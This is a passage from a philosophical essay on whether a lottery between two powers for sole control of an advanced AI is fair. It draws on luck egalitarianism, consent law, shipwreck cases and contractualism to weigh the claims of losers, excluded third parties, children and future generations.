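The gamble's expected value is 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 200 = 195 per person. Lucky and Unlucky could therefore expect 390 in total, but they have only 300. In such cases Knight would reduce everyone's entitlement by the same percentage, which leaves each with 150.

Knight considers two main defences of letting Lucky keep the 200. One, from Dworkin, is that sharing deprives gamblers of the life they prefer. Knight replies that everyone accepts dominant gambles, even people who dislike risk, and that refusing to share deprives those people of the safer life they prefer. Society could separately compensate any gamblers who would miss the excitement.

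The other defence, from Daniel Markovits, is that sharing puts winners beneath losers by giving losers part of the benefit of the winners' bets. He adds that gamblers accept unequal results as part of the bet, so letting the results stand expresses solidarity between them. Knight replies that taking a dominant gamble shows only that people are rational, and that Unlucky never authorised Lucky to end up with twice as much.

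This last reply is weaker against North. Lucky and Unlucky gambled separately, whereas South signed an agreement that the winner would have sole control. Knight would probably answer that signing was the only rational option. But South's promise also gave North a reason to risk its own share, and Unlucky gave Lucky no such reason.

### When the draw is a dominant gamble

The draw is dominant if the race is the only alternative, but not if the compromise is also available.

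| Chance of getting at least | Draw | Race | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 60 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 100 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

The draw is never worse than the race, and it offers a chance of getting 100 that the race does not. But a party that gives up the compromise for the draw risks getting 0 instead of 40. An egalitarian who accepted Knight's argument only as far as the fourth step could therefore say that South took a real gamble only if the compromise was on offer. If the compromise was not on offer, South did what anyone would have done, so its choice is a poor reason to leave it with 0.

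Knight thinks the claim cannot be limited to losers of dominant gambles. If North offered a compromise worth only 1 to each party, the draw would no longer be dominant, because its worst result would be slightly worse than the compromise. Under that limit, North could remove South's claim by making this nearly worthless offer.

Sandbu's view suggests instead compensating people for risks they could not reasonably avoid. But with any cutoff for what counts as reasonably avoidable, a tiny improvement in the safe option could turn full compensation into none. Compensation could shrink gradually as the safe option improves, but Knight thinks this would be unfair to keen gamblers. Suppose two people lose the same gamble, one after turning down a safe 160 and the other after turning down a safe 150. If both would have gambled in either case, it seems arbitrary to give the first less. A defender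 of the gradual approach could reply that the first person turned down more security.

Knight also objects to tests like the one Hyams used in 2017, which would compensate only losers who would have swapped the gamble for its safe equivalent. Under such a test, if a cautious South lost to an adventurous North, South would be entitled to compensation and North would be entitled to keep its winnings, but they could not both get what they were due.

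On Knight's own view, North and South should each get the expected value of the draw, which is 50. Applying this requires treating the two parties' numbers as comparable. If North could share control without loss, it would owe South half of its 100. But shared control is worth only 40 to each, or 80 in total, so Knight's rule for shortfalls reduces both entitlements by a fifth, from 50 to 40. North would therefore owe South something very like the compromise. If each side's aims were so all-or-nothing that shared control was worth only 5 to each, sharing control equally would take 95 from North to give South 5. Knight allows egalitarians to care about total well-being too, so they need not insist on equality in that case. North could instead have the AI do some work for South.

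This result is persuasive if the race was the only alternative. Both parties would still have agreed to a draw that left each with 40, since the race is worth only 30, so Dworkin's fear that nobody would gamble if winners had to share does not apply here. The collapse of the talks no longer prevents a compromise either, because the winner can adopt one without anyone else's agreement.

But Knight would give South the same 40 if it had turned down the compromise, which is much harder to accept because South wanted the chance of 100 and knew the risk. Knight suggests that people who would let such a result stand are moved by values other than equality, such as the benefits of letting people pursue their own interests. Perhaps they are, but those values could still give North a good reason to keep what it won.

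### Innocent choices

Eyal (2007), in *Egalitarian Justice and Innocent Choice*, proposes that a disadvantage is unjust unless the person culpably chose to risk it. On this view, a choice is culpable only if it is both free and at least somewhat wrong.

Eyal describes a man called Hero, who leaves his own empty house to burn while he saves a neighbour's baby. Another neighbour, Inconsiderate, hears the baby crying but tries to save his own empty house first. Both men's houses burn down, and the government compensates only Inconsiderate. Hero freely chose to risk his house, but it seems unjust for him to bear his loss alone. Eyal also describes a woman called Acceptable, whose choice is less admirable. She stays in a county that has an earthquake once in a thousand years, because moving would be a nuisance. Eyal thinks she should also be compensated if an earthquake destroys her house, because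 staying was not wrong.

In the running example, the draw is better for South than the race, so South can prefer it without Hero's courage. South would be more like Hero if it were far ahead in the race. If it had a 90 percent chance of winning, the race would be worth 0.9 × 60 = 54 to it, and it would give up 4 by entering an even draw to spare East the danger. If South then lost, Eyal's view would support its having a strong claim to compensation, perhaps partly from other countries that the race would have endangered.

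South's motives may be mixed, however. Eyal considers most gambling slightly wrong, because gamblers hope to end up better off than people who did not bet and to keep the difference. The same criticism applies to South if it enters the draw hoping to win sole control and has no plan to share the benefits with East. By contrast, Eyal considers it innocent to risk $100 for a very good chance of $1,000,000 after committing to give any winnings to charity or share them equally among all citizens. If this gambler loses but then finds $100 in the street, that is good news. South's choice would be most clearly innocent if it entered to avert the race and had promised East a fair share of the benefits of winning.

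If South turned down the compromise because it wanted more for itself, its choice would be harder to call innocent. If the race was the only alternative, entering the draw was at least less dangerous. But Eyal also accepts that an express waiver can end a claim regardless of these considerations, as when a gambler signs an agreement with a casino. So even an innocent South might have no right to take control back, because it promised to leave the winner in control. Its innocence would count more if it asked for help, which it never promised not to do.

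### The patient who must say yes

A surgeon tells a woman that she will die unless he amputates her leg. She agrees, because she has no acceptable alternative. If that made her consent invalid, the surgeon could not lawfully save her, which is absurd. North can likewise argue that South's consent to the draw is valid even though South agreed because everything else was worse, since people usually agree to things for that reason.

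The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* gives the example of a very sick rich person who can survive only by taking an extremely unpleasant drug. Giving her the drug is clearly permissible if she consents. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, American military doctors could also permissibly amputate the legs of victims who consented, even if careless builders or past American policy had contributed to the injuries. This second example counts against the objection that a poor person's consent is different because injustice, not nature, has limited the choices. So North could accept South's agreement even if past injustice explained why South was so badly prepared for a race.

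Cohen holds that an unfair result can be legitimate, but Knight does not see how choices that no rational person would decline could make it so. The surgery example also counts against this doubt. Few rational patients would decline a life-saving operation, yet without their consent it would be assault. The patient could have refused, even though she would have died, so her agreement was not a formality.

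Olsaretti's test is more useful for deciding who should bear the consequences of a choice, which is how Olsaretti presents it. The woman's consent permits the amputation, but nobody would say she must pay for her own artificial leg because she chose the amputation. South's agreement can similarly permit North to hold the draw and take control without showing that South must bear every hardship that follows. The claims that Knight and Eyal defend are also best understood this way, as claims to compensation that do not require anyone to treat the agreement as void.

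North still differs from the surgeon, because North gains the control that South loses, while the surgeon does not get the patient's leg. North is more like a surgeon who offers to operate in return for the patient's house. The patient's consent would still be valid, but the terms might be outrageous.

### Valid consent on unfair terms

Courts sometimes accept that a person agreed to pay but reject the agreed price. In 1903 an English judge heard the case of a tug master who had offered to help a ship in danger for "£1,000 or no rope". The ship's master had agreed. The judge ruled that the tug was entitled to payment for the rescue but reduced the sum to £200. American courts can refuse to enforce a contract that is "unconscionable". In 1965 a federal appeals court in Washington explained that this generally means both that one side had no meaningful choice and that the terms unreasonably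 favour the other side. The case concerned a shop whose credit contracts let it take back everything a customer had bought over several years if she missed a payment on her latest purchase.

An even draw would meet the first condition if the race was the only alternative and too dreadful to face. It would not meet the second, because the race was equally dreadful for North and both parties had the same chance in the draw. People in the same emergency can make a fair agreement even if none of them has a good option.

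Shipwrecks have produced stark examples. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *United States v. Holmes*, the American ship *William Brown* hit an iceberg 250 miles from land in 1841, and 31 passengers who could not fit into its two boats went down with it. One of the boats leaked, and its crew threw more than a dozen passengers overboard. A jury convicted a sailor, Alexander Holmes, of manslaughter. In *United States v. Holmes* (1842), Justice Baldwin told the jury that sailors who were not needed to operate the boat should be sacrificed before passengers, and that people with equal claims should draw lots.

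The England and Wales High Court took a less favourable view of lots in *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens* (1884). Three men and a boy were adrift in an open boat, probably more than 1,000 miles from land. After more than a week without food, Dudley proposed drawing lots to decide who should die. A sailor called Brooks refused, and nobody asked the boy. The next day Dudley killed the boy, with Stephens's agreement, and the three men ate him. The court held that this was murder and that necessity was no defence. It also thought it strange that the American court had recommended lots.

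Baldwin valued lots because they treat people with equal claims equally, whether or not anyone has an attractive alternative. But this reason applies only if somebody has to bear a loss, as when two patients need the same kidney, so it supports a lottery over the AI only when no workable compromise exists. The English judgment is also a warning that choosing a victim fairly does not by itself make it right to harm the victim.

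Terms are more likely to be unfair when one side is much more desperate than the other. Suppose an earthquake wrecks South's laboratory and cuts its chance of winning the race to one in ten. The race is now worth 0.1 × 60 = 6 to South and 0.9 × 60 = 54 to North. In a draw with 100 tickets, South would accept anything above 6 and North would insist on more than 54. The other 40 tickets are the gain from avoiding the race. If North offers South 7 tickets, it takes 39 of those 40, much as the tug master did. Dividing the gain equally would give South 6 + 20 = 26 tickets and North 74.

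South might ask for even more, because it paid for half of the AI and did not cause the earthquake. Luck egalitarians would sympathise, since the earthquake was brute luck. But North would rather race than accept fewer than 54 tickets, so South cannot get an even draw unless North makes a sacrifice. Whichever standard is right, 7 tickets are hard to defend, although South's agreement to take them was valid in the same way as the patient's.

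If South loses with 7 tickets, the natural remedy is to correct the odds, as the English judge corrected the price of the rope. North could hold a second draw that gives South about a 20.4 percent chance. South's overall chance would then be 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.204, or about 26 percent. South could not demand sole control, because it would probably have lost on fair terms too.

A person can benefit from unfair terms without being at fault for them. In 1992 Russia began giving every citizen a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles. People could exchange the vouchers for shares in state companies, put them into investment funds or sell them. Prices rose more than twentyfold that year, destroying many families' savings, and many people quickly sold their vouchers for small sums. A small number of owners later gained control of much of Russian industry, partly through deals that did not involve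 vouchers.

A family that sold its voucher to buy food made a valid sale. It could not reclaim the voucher from a buyer who had paid the market price just because the shares later became valuable. It had a better complaint against the officials who designed the scheme, because they let people sell a lasting share in the country's wealth when they most needed cash. The officials could instead have issued shares that nobody could sell for several years.

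South might face a similar temptation during a famine. Suppose it has 50 of the 100 tickets and sells 40 to North for grain. The grain saves lives, so South has good reason to agree. But North is the only buyer and sets the price, so North cannot blame the market or an official if the terms are poor. The parties could prevent this by agreeing at the start to ban ticket sales. If it is too late for that, North could send enough grain to end the famine whether or not South sells, and only then offer to buy the tickets.

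## People who never agreed

East signed nothing. North and South may have agreed freely, on fair terms and with all the facts in front of them, but the draw is still brute luck for East, because East could not decline it. Other people may be in a similar position for different reasons:

- People whom the draw leaves out. East has no ticket, and nobody asked for its opinion.
- People whom somebody enters without asking. North and South might give East a ticket and tell it afterwards.
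- People whose government or company agrees for them, including those who voted against.
- Children, who are too young to agree.
- People who are not yet born.

Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, sorts the people a risk concerns by three roles: facing the risk, benefiting from it and making the decision. One person can have more than one of these roles.

| | Faces the risk | Could benefit | Helps to decide |
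|---|---|---|---|
| North and South | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| East without a ticket | Yes | No | No |
| East with a ticket it never asked for | Yes | Yes | No |
| A citizen of South who voted against | Yes | Yes | Yes, but lost the vote |
| A child in South | Yes | Yes | No |
| Someone born in South later | Yes | Yes | No |

A ticket makes East a possible beneficiary, but East still has no part in the decision.

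### Agreeing on someone else's behalf

A representative can bind someone only within the authority that person gave. Suppose a woman sends a friend to an auction to buy a sofa for up to £500. If he buys one for £450, she must pay for it even if she dislikes the colour, but if he buys a boat, a seller who knew about her instructions cannot make her pay.

North and South cannot represent East by this standard, because East gave them no authority. It is harder to say whether South's government can represent its own people. Voters chose it to set taxes and sign treaties, and the agreement with North is a kind of treaty. But voters give a government power for only a few years, and if South loses the draw, its government will have given away a say over the AI that every later government would otherwise have had. Many countries require a referendum or an unusually large majority to change the constitution.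 Losing all say over the AI would change South's public life more than most constitutional amendments do, so winning an ordinary election doesn't seem to give a government enough authority to enter the draw.

Representatives also have less freedom to gamble than people risking their own property. The trustee of a pension fund may bet her own savings on a horse, but not the pensioners', even at good odds. She may take a risk with the fund only if it suits the pensioners.

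A single figure for a whole country can hide disagreement among its citizens about the draw. Suppose the draw is worth 50 to every citizen of South, while the compromise is worth 30 to three fifths of them and 55 to the other two fifths. The compromise is then worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 55 = 40 on average, as in the running example. The draw would win a referendum by 60 percent to 40, but the minority would lose a compromise they prefer.

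A nurse in South who voted against the draw lost a fair vote, so she has a reason to accept South's entry. If North dealt honestly with an elected government, she cannot ask North to treat that entry as void. But she did not consent to the draw and could not decline it on her own, so her loss looks like brute luck by Dworkin's definition. That gives her a claim on the citizens who outvoted her. For example, if South has to ration medicine after losing, it should not start with the regions that voted no. She also still has a complaint against North if it attacks the hospital where she works.

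If South is a company, its directors can perhaps stake what the shareholders own, and a shareholder who dislikes the plan can sell. A citizen cannot leave a country so easily. Hume compared the citizen who stays to a man carried aboard a ship asleep, who can leave only by jumping into the sea. The company's customers did not appoint the directors, though they may depend on the AI more than the shareholders do.

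South could protect its minority by giving it a veto. Some ethnically divided democracies give each community a veto to protect its vital interests, at the risk of deadlock. *Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies* (2025) argues that a veto should have to pass a test of public reason, which roughly means that a community must give reasons the others could accept. The community's own view of its vital interests cannot be decisive, because the arrangement has to be fair to everyone's interests. A minority that feared for its schools and hospitals could probably justify blocking the draw, but one that blocked it only to bargain for a larger share of the budget could not.

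### When everyone can refuse

North and South could avoid disputes about representation by asking for the consent of everyone the draw would affect. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, explains why this fails in a large society. If nobody could impose a risk without the consent of everyone exposed to it, any resident of a town could stop all the others from driving there. A driver could in turn stop the neighbours from heating their houses with coal, because the smoke is bad for the lungs. People would constantly block each other, in what Hansson calls "a society of stalemates".

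The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that informed consent gives patients a veto, so one patient with no medical training can overrule many expert physicians. But an operation mainly affects one person's body, whereas a power station or a draw over an AI affects many people, so one person's refusal would decide the matter for all of them. It may also be impossible to list everyone affected. And informed consent asks people to accept or reject a finished plan, when they may want to help design it. East, for example, might care more about proposing a better compromise than about stopping the draw.

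One reply is that groups can sometimes use a veto, and that when a veto would give people too much power, their influence can be proportional to what they stand to lose. A village that would lose its only well should have more say over a new road than a driver who would save two minutes. By this standard, East has a strong claim to take part. It is a single party, North and South know how to reach it, and it could lose as much as they could. The danger of stalemate is a poor reason to leave East out, though it does justify not asking every farmer there separately.

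If East had a veto, it might still hold out for a large payment, and the parties might end up racing. North and South could promise that the winner will leave East's farms, hospitals and computer networks alone. They would then need East's consent for less, because they would be staking mostly what belongs to them.

### What East would have agreed to

North might say that East would have agreed if asked. Surgeons reason this way about an unconscious patient, but only because she cannot answer and may die before she wakes. East can answer, and if North and South have time to arrange a draw, they probably have time to ask.

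Dworkin made a more general objection in a 1973 essay on John Rawls. He argued that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". If a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, before he learned it was valuable, that does not justify forcing him to sell it for $100 on Wednesday.

Dworkin did think imaginary agreements could help in an argument. If poker players discover mid-hand that a card is missing, one of them might say they would all have agreed beforehand to abandon the hand. This is a vivid way of saying that abandoning it is obviously fair. The player with the best cards should agree because it is fair, not because a contract that never existed requires it.

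So North has to show that the draw is fair to East. Suppose that the options have the following average values, and that we can compare these values between parties, which the running example does not normally assume.

| Option | North and South, each | East |
|---|---|---|
| Draw between North and South | 50 | 0 |
| Draw with an equal chance for all three | 33 | 33 |
| Compromise between North and South | 40 | 15 |
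| Race | 30 | 10 |

East gets 0 from a draw between North and South, because the winner gives East's aims no weight. East does better under the compromise, because a policy that both North and South can accept happens to protect some of what East relies on. East would refuse the two-way draw, but it would choose a three-way draw over every other option in the table. North and South prefer the two-way draw to the compromise but rank the three-way draw below it, because they would get 33 each instead of 40.

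Rawls imagined a different choice, in which people choose principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they are. Suppose someone behind the veil thinks they are equally likely to be North, South or East, and wants the highest average. Either draw offers an average of 100 ÷ 3, or about 33, and the compromise offers (40 + 40 + 15) ÷ 3, or about 32. This person would choose a draw and would not care whether East had a ticket. But an imaginary chance of having been North does not give the real East any chance of winning.

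A more cautious person, who wanted the best worst-case result, would choose the compromise, because it guarantees everyone at least 15. Rawls favoured this kind of caution. James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, explains that for Rawls a gamble at known odds is a poor model for a choice that affects a person's prospects for a whole life and could even leave them enslaved. Rawls claimed that only the cautious approach lets us explain to those who end up worst off why they have received their due.

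Hansson doubts that an imaginary agreement can settle such questions. People follow different rules when they choose under risk, and nobody has shown that they would all reach the same agreement. If they did all follow the same rule, that rule would give the answer without a contract. Dworkin makes a similar point about the poker hand.

Hyams uses hypothetical choice more narrowly, to help decide when an inequality is fair. Suppose a man walks across thin ice, falls through and loses 50 in total. Setting out lowered his prospects by 20, and he lost another 30 when he fell through. Hyams holds him responsible for the 20 because he chose to walk there. But he has to bear the other 30 only if he would have turned down a safe option with the same expected result.

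This second test could count against East if it were extended to people who chose nothing. Suppose East has a ticket, loses, and has such all-or-nothing aims that it would have refused a guaranteed third of the control. The inequality between East and the winner might then be fair by Hyams's standard. But East could still complain that nobody asked it, just as a man who loves roulette can complain that somebody dragged him into a casino, whether or not he has a claim to his money back. If East had no ticket, the draw lowered its prospects from 15 to 0, and no choice of East's, real or hypothetical, could justify the change.

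### Whether the risk is acceptable to each person

Contractualists try to justify actions to people without relying on their agreement. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) describes the view, whose best-known defender is T. M. Scanlon, as holding that an action is right if and only if it is permitted by a principle that no individual can reasonably reject for personal reasons. To apply the view, we compare the strongest individual complaint against each option, without adding up different people's complaints. If we can either save Ann from a terminal illness or spare any number of other people a mild headache, we should save Ann, because nobody with a headache has a complaint as strong as hers.

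Complaints about risks are harder to compare. Rüger discusses Johann Frick's example of a virus that will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines. Full health counts as 10, life with one paralysed leg as 8, and death as 0.

| Vaccine | What it does | Expected value for a child |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Saves every child, but paralyses one leg | 8 |
| 2 | Gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of full health and a 0.1 percent chance of death | 9.99 |
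| 3 | Saves 999,000 children unharmed, but cannot save 1,000 children whose names are known | 10 for most, 0 for the 1,000 |

Frick and James defend ex ante contractualism, on which a person's complaint depends on their chances beforehand. Vaccine 2 gives Ann an expected value of 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 0 = 9.99, which is better than the 8 she gets from Vaccine 1. The same is true of every other child. So a doctor who chooses Vaccine 2 can tell each of them, including those who later die, "I did what was best for you when I had to choose." The doctor cannot say this to the 1,000 children whom Vaccine 3 is certain to fail. Frick therefore ranks Vaccine 2 first, Vaccine 1 second and Vaccine 3 last.

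On the ex post version, a person's complaint depends on what actually happens to them. Scanlon took this approach in 1998, as did Sophia Reibetanz, though Scanlon later changed his mind and credited Frick's argument. Vaccine 2 will almost certainly kill about 1,000 children. A child who dies has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg, so on this view we should choose Vaccine 1. Vaccines 2 and 3 are probably equally bad on this view, because about the same number of children die.

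Without a ticket, East is like the children whom Vaccine 3 is certain to fail. With a fair ticket, it is like a child who gets Vaccine 2, though East's odds are much worse. The compromise is like Vaccine 1, because it disappoints everyone somewhat but leaves everyone with something.

Ex ante contractualists would want East to have a ticket. East would be 33 worse off if it were left out, whereas North and South would each be about 17 worse off if it were included. They would also favour the three-way draw over the compromise, because East would be about 18 worse off under the compromise, while North and South would be only about 7 worse off in the draw.

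Ex post contractualists would probably favour the compromise. Either draw leaves one party with 100 and two with 0, while the lowest result under the compromise is 15. This assumes that whoever ends up worst off has the strongest complaint. If only the gap between two results mattered, a party that would have won the draw could complain that the compromise left it at least 60 worse off, which is more than any loser would lose by the draw. However, James suggests that benefits a person merely goes without should count only in suitable contexts. Missing the chance to rule alone is a weak complaint compared with having no influence at all.

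The ex ante view gives East a good chance of winning but allows it to end with nothing. The ex post view protects East from that outcome but treats a fair chance of winning the same as no chance, which East would surely regard as different.

### Objections to both versions

Rüger argues that the ex ante view can lead to sacrificing one person to spare others a minor harm, a result contractualists wanted to avoid. Suppose a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes. You must let him shoot either at one box of ordinary glass, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, whose thick glass will stop the bullets, though each person inside will be scarred for life. Life with the scars counts as 9.5 out of 10. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, then under contractualism you should save her.

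Now suppose the boxes are opaque, and nobody knows who is in which. If the villain shoots at the ordinary box, each hostage can expect 25/26 × 10, or about 9.62. If he shoots at the others, each can expect 1/26 × 10 + 25/26 × 9.5, or about 9.52. On the ex ante view, you should then let the person in the ordinary box die. Rüger cannot see why making the boxes opaque should make such a difference. Frick's defenders could reply that each hostage would want you to choose this way, and that the larger number of hostages matters only because it improves each one's chances.

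The same problem could arise with East's ticket. Suppose a clerk has already sealed the winner's name in an envelope, and as far as anyone knows, each party has a one-in-three chance. On the ex ante view, this is acceptable. If the clerk then learns that the name is not East's, East is in the same position as a party with no ticket, although the name in the envelope has not changed. Rüger would not redo the draw, because that would only favour East at someone else's expense. It seems right that a leak should not cancel a fair draw. But this suggests that a person's chances, as estimated at the last moment, cannot be all that matters.

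The ex post view has trouble permitting ordinary activities such as driving, because driving will kill somebody and no driver's convenience outweighs a death. Fried (2012), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that many contractualist principles are aggregation under another name, and that the rest would rule out all action if applied to everyday conduct that puts others at risk. James sees a dilemma for contractualists. If they look at actual outcomes, they can hardly justify most public policy, but if they look only at expected outcomes, their view may become hard to distinguish from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. James thinks the ex ante version can avoid the second problem.

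North may also appeal to how many people a race would endanger. Frick describes Jones, a miner trapped underground. The money for rescuing him could instead cut the risk of a fatal accident from 3 percent to 1 percent for each of 100 other miners, which would save two lives on average. Frick would rescue Jones, because a claim to be saved from certain death is stronger than a claim to have a small risk reduced. Rüger replies that an ex post contractualist could agree, since the chance that at least two of the others would die because the money went to Jones is only about 60 percent.

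With 1,000 other miners, the money would save 20 lives on average. Frick accepts that at some number it becomes wrong to rescue Jones, and that contractualism then needs help from other principles. East could be in Jones's position. North would have a serious argument for holding a draw without East if it spared a thousand towns elsewhere a 2 percent risk of destruction, even though East would be left with nothing. The argument fails if a draw that included East would prevent the race just as well.

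### A ticket is not consent

Suppose a stranger enters your car in a raffle with two other cars of the same value, without asking you. You get one of the three tickets, and the winner gets all the cars. If you lose, the stranger still has no right to take your car, even though your chances were fair and you might have accepted if asked.

Giving East a fair ticket resolves its complaint that it had no chance, but not its complaint that North and South decided without asking it. East has not promised to leave the winner in control, permitted anything the winner might later do to it, or waived any claim to help. North might reply that East would have kept the prize if it had won. That is probably true, but East's willingness to keep a prize does not mean it agreed to bear a loss.

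The ticket counts for more when somebody has to lose, as when two patients need the same kidney. North and South could say this of their own case if the compromise had collapsed and a race was about to begin, but while the compromise is available, they are choosing to create a loser.

Spiekermann wants losers to be told "you could easily have won", a reason that falls between the ex ante and ex post views. It is given after the event but depends on facts that held before it. Losing does not by itself give someone a veto. North can truthfully give East this reason if East had a real ticket in a coin toss or similar lottery, but not otherwise.

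Spiekermann uses this idea to criticise Frick, who treats hidden facts and real chance alike. Suppose a vaccine is certain to fail 1,000 children because of their genes, and there is no time to find out which ones. Frick thinks this vaccine can be as acceptable as Vaccine 2. Spiekermann objects that those children could never have been among the winners, since a child with different genes would have been somebody else.

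It is harder to say how much this reason should weigh. Michael Otsuka imagines two ways to save many people in the American Midwest. One spins a roulette wheel that will kill one of 40 million Californians, each with an equal chance. The other paralyses one Californian, whose identity is already fixed by genes but unknown to anyone. Otsuka thinks the wheel is harder to justify, because the victim dies. Spiekermann replies only that the wheel's victim could truthfully be told "you could easily have won", and that this might be enough to favour the wheel. That seems to matter much less than being alive. For East, too, safeguards against the worst results may matter more than a chance of winning the lottery.

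### A fair system of risks

Hansson begins with a right not to be exposed to risk by others, and asks when other considerations override it. If a benefit to anybody were enough to override it, North and South could expose East to the draw for their own gain. If the benefit had to go to the person at risk, people could stop strangers from driving past their homes. Hansson therefore lets people exchange risks. I may endanger you slightly by driving because you may do the same to me. The exchange can also be indirect. One town may put up with fumes from a factory whose products it never uses, while another town puts up with fumes from a factory that makes products the first town needs.

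Such a system could still be unfair. Hansson imagines a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. North and South might treat East this way by promising it 11 after the draw, just above the 10 it can expect from a race. Hansson's final rule would forbid this, because it allows people to expose someone to a risk only as part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

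A draw without East fails this rule. A three-way draw does better, since it gives East the same chance as the others and better prospects than a race would. But one draw is hardly a system like driving, where people exchange risks every day and the advantages have time to reach almost everyone. Hansson makes a related point about choosing whatever has the best average result. Choosing this way is fairly safe for seat belt rules, because good and bad luck even out over many accidents, but nothing could even out a nuclear war. The three parties will hold only one draw, so a party that loses will not get a turn later.

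### Children and people not yet born

Parents accept risks for their children all the time. A parent who chooses Vaccine 2 for Ann is acting for her sake and has done nothing wrong, even if Ann dies. A parent in South who votes for the draw may instead be acting for an all-or-nothing cause, such as a whole society devoted to one god. A five-year-old has no such aim and may never acquire it. The compromise might be worth 40 to her parents and 80 to her, if she mostly needs good medicine and an interesting job from the AI. A guardian who cared only about her would then turn down the draw.

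When she grows up, she can say that she never promised to leave North in control. North can reply that somebody had to decide for her, and that her parents were the natural choice. This is a fair answer to her complaint that South entered the draw, but a weaker one if she asks for a small say in how the AI runs her town.

A woman born in South a century later is in a stranger position. The winner's policies will affect where people live and work, whom they meet and when they have children, so if South had won, her grandparents might never have met and she would almost certainly not exist. North cannot tell her "you could easily have won", for the same reason that Spiekermann gives about the doomed children. She also cannot say that she would have been better off if South had won.

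A person born on the losing side after the lottery can still complain without comparing her life with another she might have had. James allows an ex ante objection in which someone who suffers a harm objects that those who took the risk could have known that a person in such a situation would probably get hurt. North and South did not know who she would be, but they knew that people would be born on the losing side and would have no say over the AI.

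North may reply that agreements often outlive the people who made them. A border treaty can last for centuries, and neighbours would fight more often if every generation could reopen it. That is a good reason for her not to try to seize the AI. But like Hume's reason for obeying governments, it is based on the value of peace and would apply even if her ancestors had agreed to nothing. It also leaves her free to ask North for a share by peaceful means, and North cannot answer her, as it could South's government, by saying that she agreed to the arrangement.

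## Whether agreement can cover the loss of everything

Suppose nothing was wrong with the agreement. North and South understood the AI and the odds, the compromise was available, and nobody made any threats. East took part in the talks and accepted a fair payment for staying out of the draw. South then loses the draw and gets 0. Any complaint South still has about losing must be based on how much it lost and for how long.

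### Stakes that nobody can wager

Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), defended people's freedom to run their own lives, even badly, but made an exception for a man who sells himself into slavery. Mill's reason for leaving people's choices alone was respect for their liberty. The sale uses the man's liberty once and then ends it, so respect for liberty gives no reason to enforce the sale. Mill wrote that the principle of freedom cannot require that a person be "free not to be free". He also doubted that any contract should be wholly irrevocable unless it concerned money.

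If people cannot sell the whole of their liberty, they cannot bet it in a lottery either, even though a lottery only risks the loss. Suppose two men throw dice, and the loser must become the winner's slave. Each has an even chance of gaining a slave, so both may think it a good bet. The odds affect whether the bet was wise, but once the dice have fallen, the winner holds the loser in slavery just as he would if he had bought him.

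Robert Nozick took the opposite view in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He believed that a free system would allow people to sell themselves into slavery. On this view, people's rights over themselves include the right to give those rights up, so the size of South's loss gives it no complaint. But Nozick added that people may choose some things only for themselves, not for others. Even if every adult in South signed the agreement, its children and later generations did not. Nozick's view therefore fully supports the draw only if everyone who bears the loss agreed to take part.

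Elizabeth Anderson (1999), in *What Is the Point of Equality?*, argues that contracts that irrevocably transfer fundamental freedoms are void because the buyer has a duty not to treat anyone that way, however much the seller wants the money. Anderson follows Kant in holding that a person's worth does not depend on anyone's wishes, including that person's own, so there are some things nobody may do to a person, even with permission. This answers the objection that a ban on slavery contracts is paternalistic because it stops adults from making a deal they want.

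If this applies to the draw, North cannot answer South with "you agreed". South would be complaining about what North does each day it keeps sole control, and South's permission would not make that acceptable. But this argument works only if losing all say over the AI is enough like losing a fundamental freedom.

### Promising what one could not keep

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls gave another reason to doubt that people can stake everything. People choosing the principles of their society must live with them for life, so they should consider what he called the strains of commitment. They cannot agree in good faith to an arrangement unless they could honour it even if the worst happened to them. Someone who accepts a terrible gamble while planning to resist if they lose has not made a real promise.

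The running example shows how large the strain could be. Suppose that South, after losing, could try to seize the AI. It would have 60 if it succeeded, as if it had won a race, and 0 if it failed. South already has 0, so it would gain on average from an attempt with even a 1 percent chance of success. If losing had left South with 15, it would gain on average only if its chance of success was above 15 ÷ 60, or 25 percent.

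A promise should restrain people even when they would gain by breaking it, and some people keep terrible promises. Soldiers have held a position until they died because they had said they would. Rawls's argument therefore does not show that nobody can honestly accept a total loss. But it applies most strongly to parties with all-or-nothing aims, who have the best reason to hold a lottery and would also find defeat the hardest to accept, because nothing else could make up for it.

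The parties might use AI systems to make the promise reliable. Forethought describes systems that would punish a breach even when punishment no longer served any purpose, much like the Soviet "Dead Hand" system for nuclear retaliation. South would then leave North in control for fear of punishment. That fear would keep the peace, but it would not show that South could accept the result, which was Rawls's concern.

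### Slavery, exile and bankruptcy

Losing the draw resembles several familiar losses without matching any of them.

| Loss | Who directs the person's daily life | Can the person leave? | Can the person recover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slavery | The owner | No | Only if the owner or the law frees them |
| Exile | The exile | Yes, to anywhere but home | Yes, if the exile ends |
| Bankruptcy | The bankrupt person | Yes | Yes, by earning again |
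| Total loss in the draw | South, except where it depends on the AI | Only to somewhere the AI does not reach | No |

South's people would not be slaves. They would keep their jobs, their parliament and control of their own bodies, and North could not order a teacher in South to work in its mines. But Anderson objects to more than owning people. She holds that equals do not live at the mercy of other people's wills, and that private domination violates freedom even when the dominated person consented to it.

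How much power North would have over South depends on what the AI does. If it only translates documents and forecasts the weather, South can buy another system or manage without one. If it runs the power grid, the hospitals and the courts, hardly anyone in South could carry out a plan that North disliked. Even if North were kind, people in South would still need its permission, as slaves do under a kind master.

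Exile can be a severe loss and still be temporary. Citizens of ancient Athens could vote to send a fellow citizen away for ten years, but he kept his property and could come home afterwards. An exile can also build a life in another city. South's loss has no end date, and if the AI affects the whole world, South has nowhere else to go.

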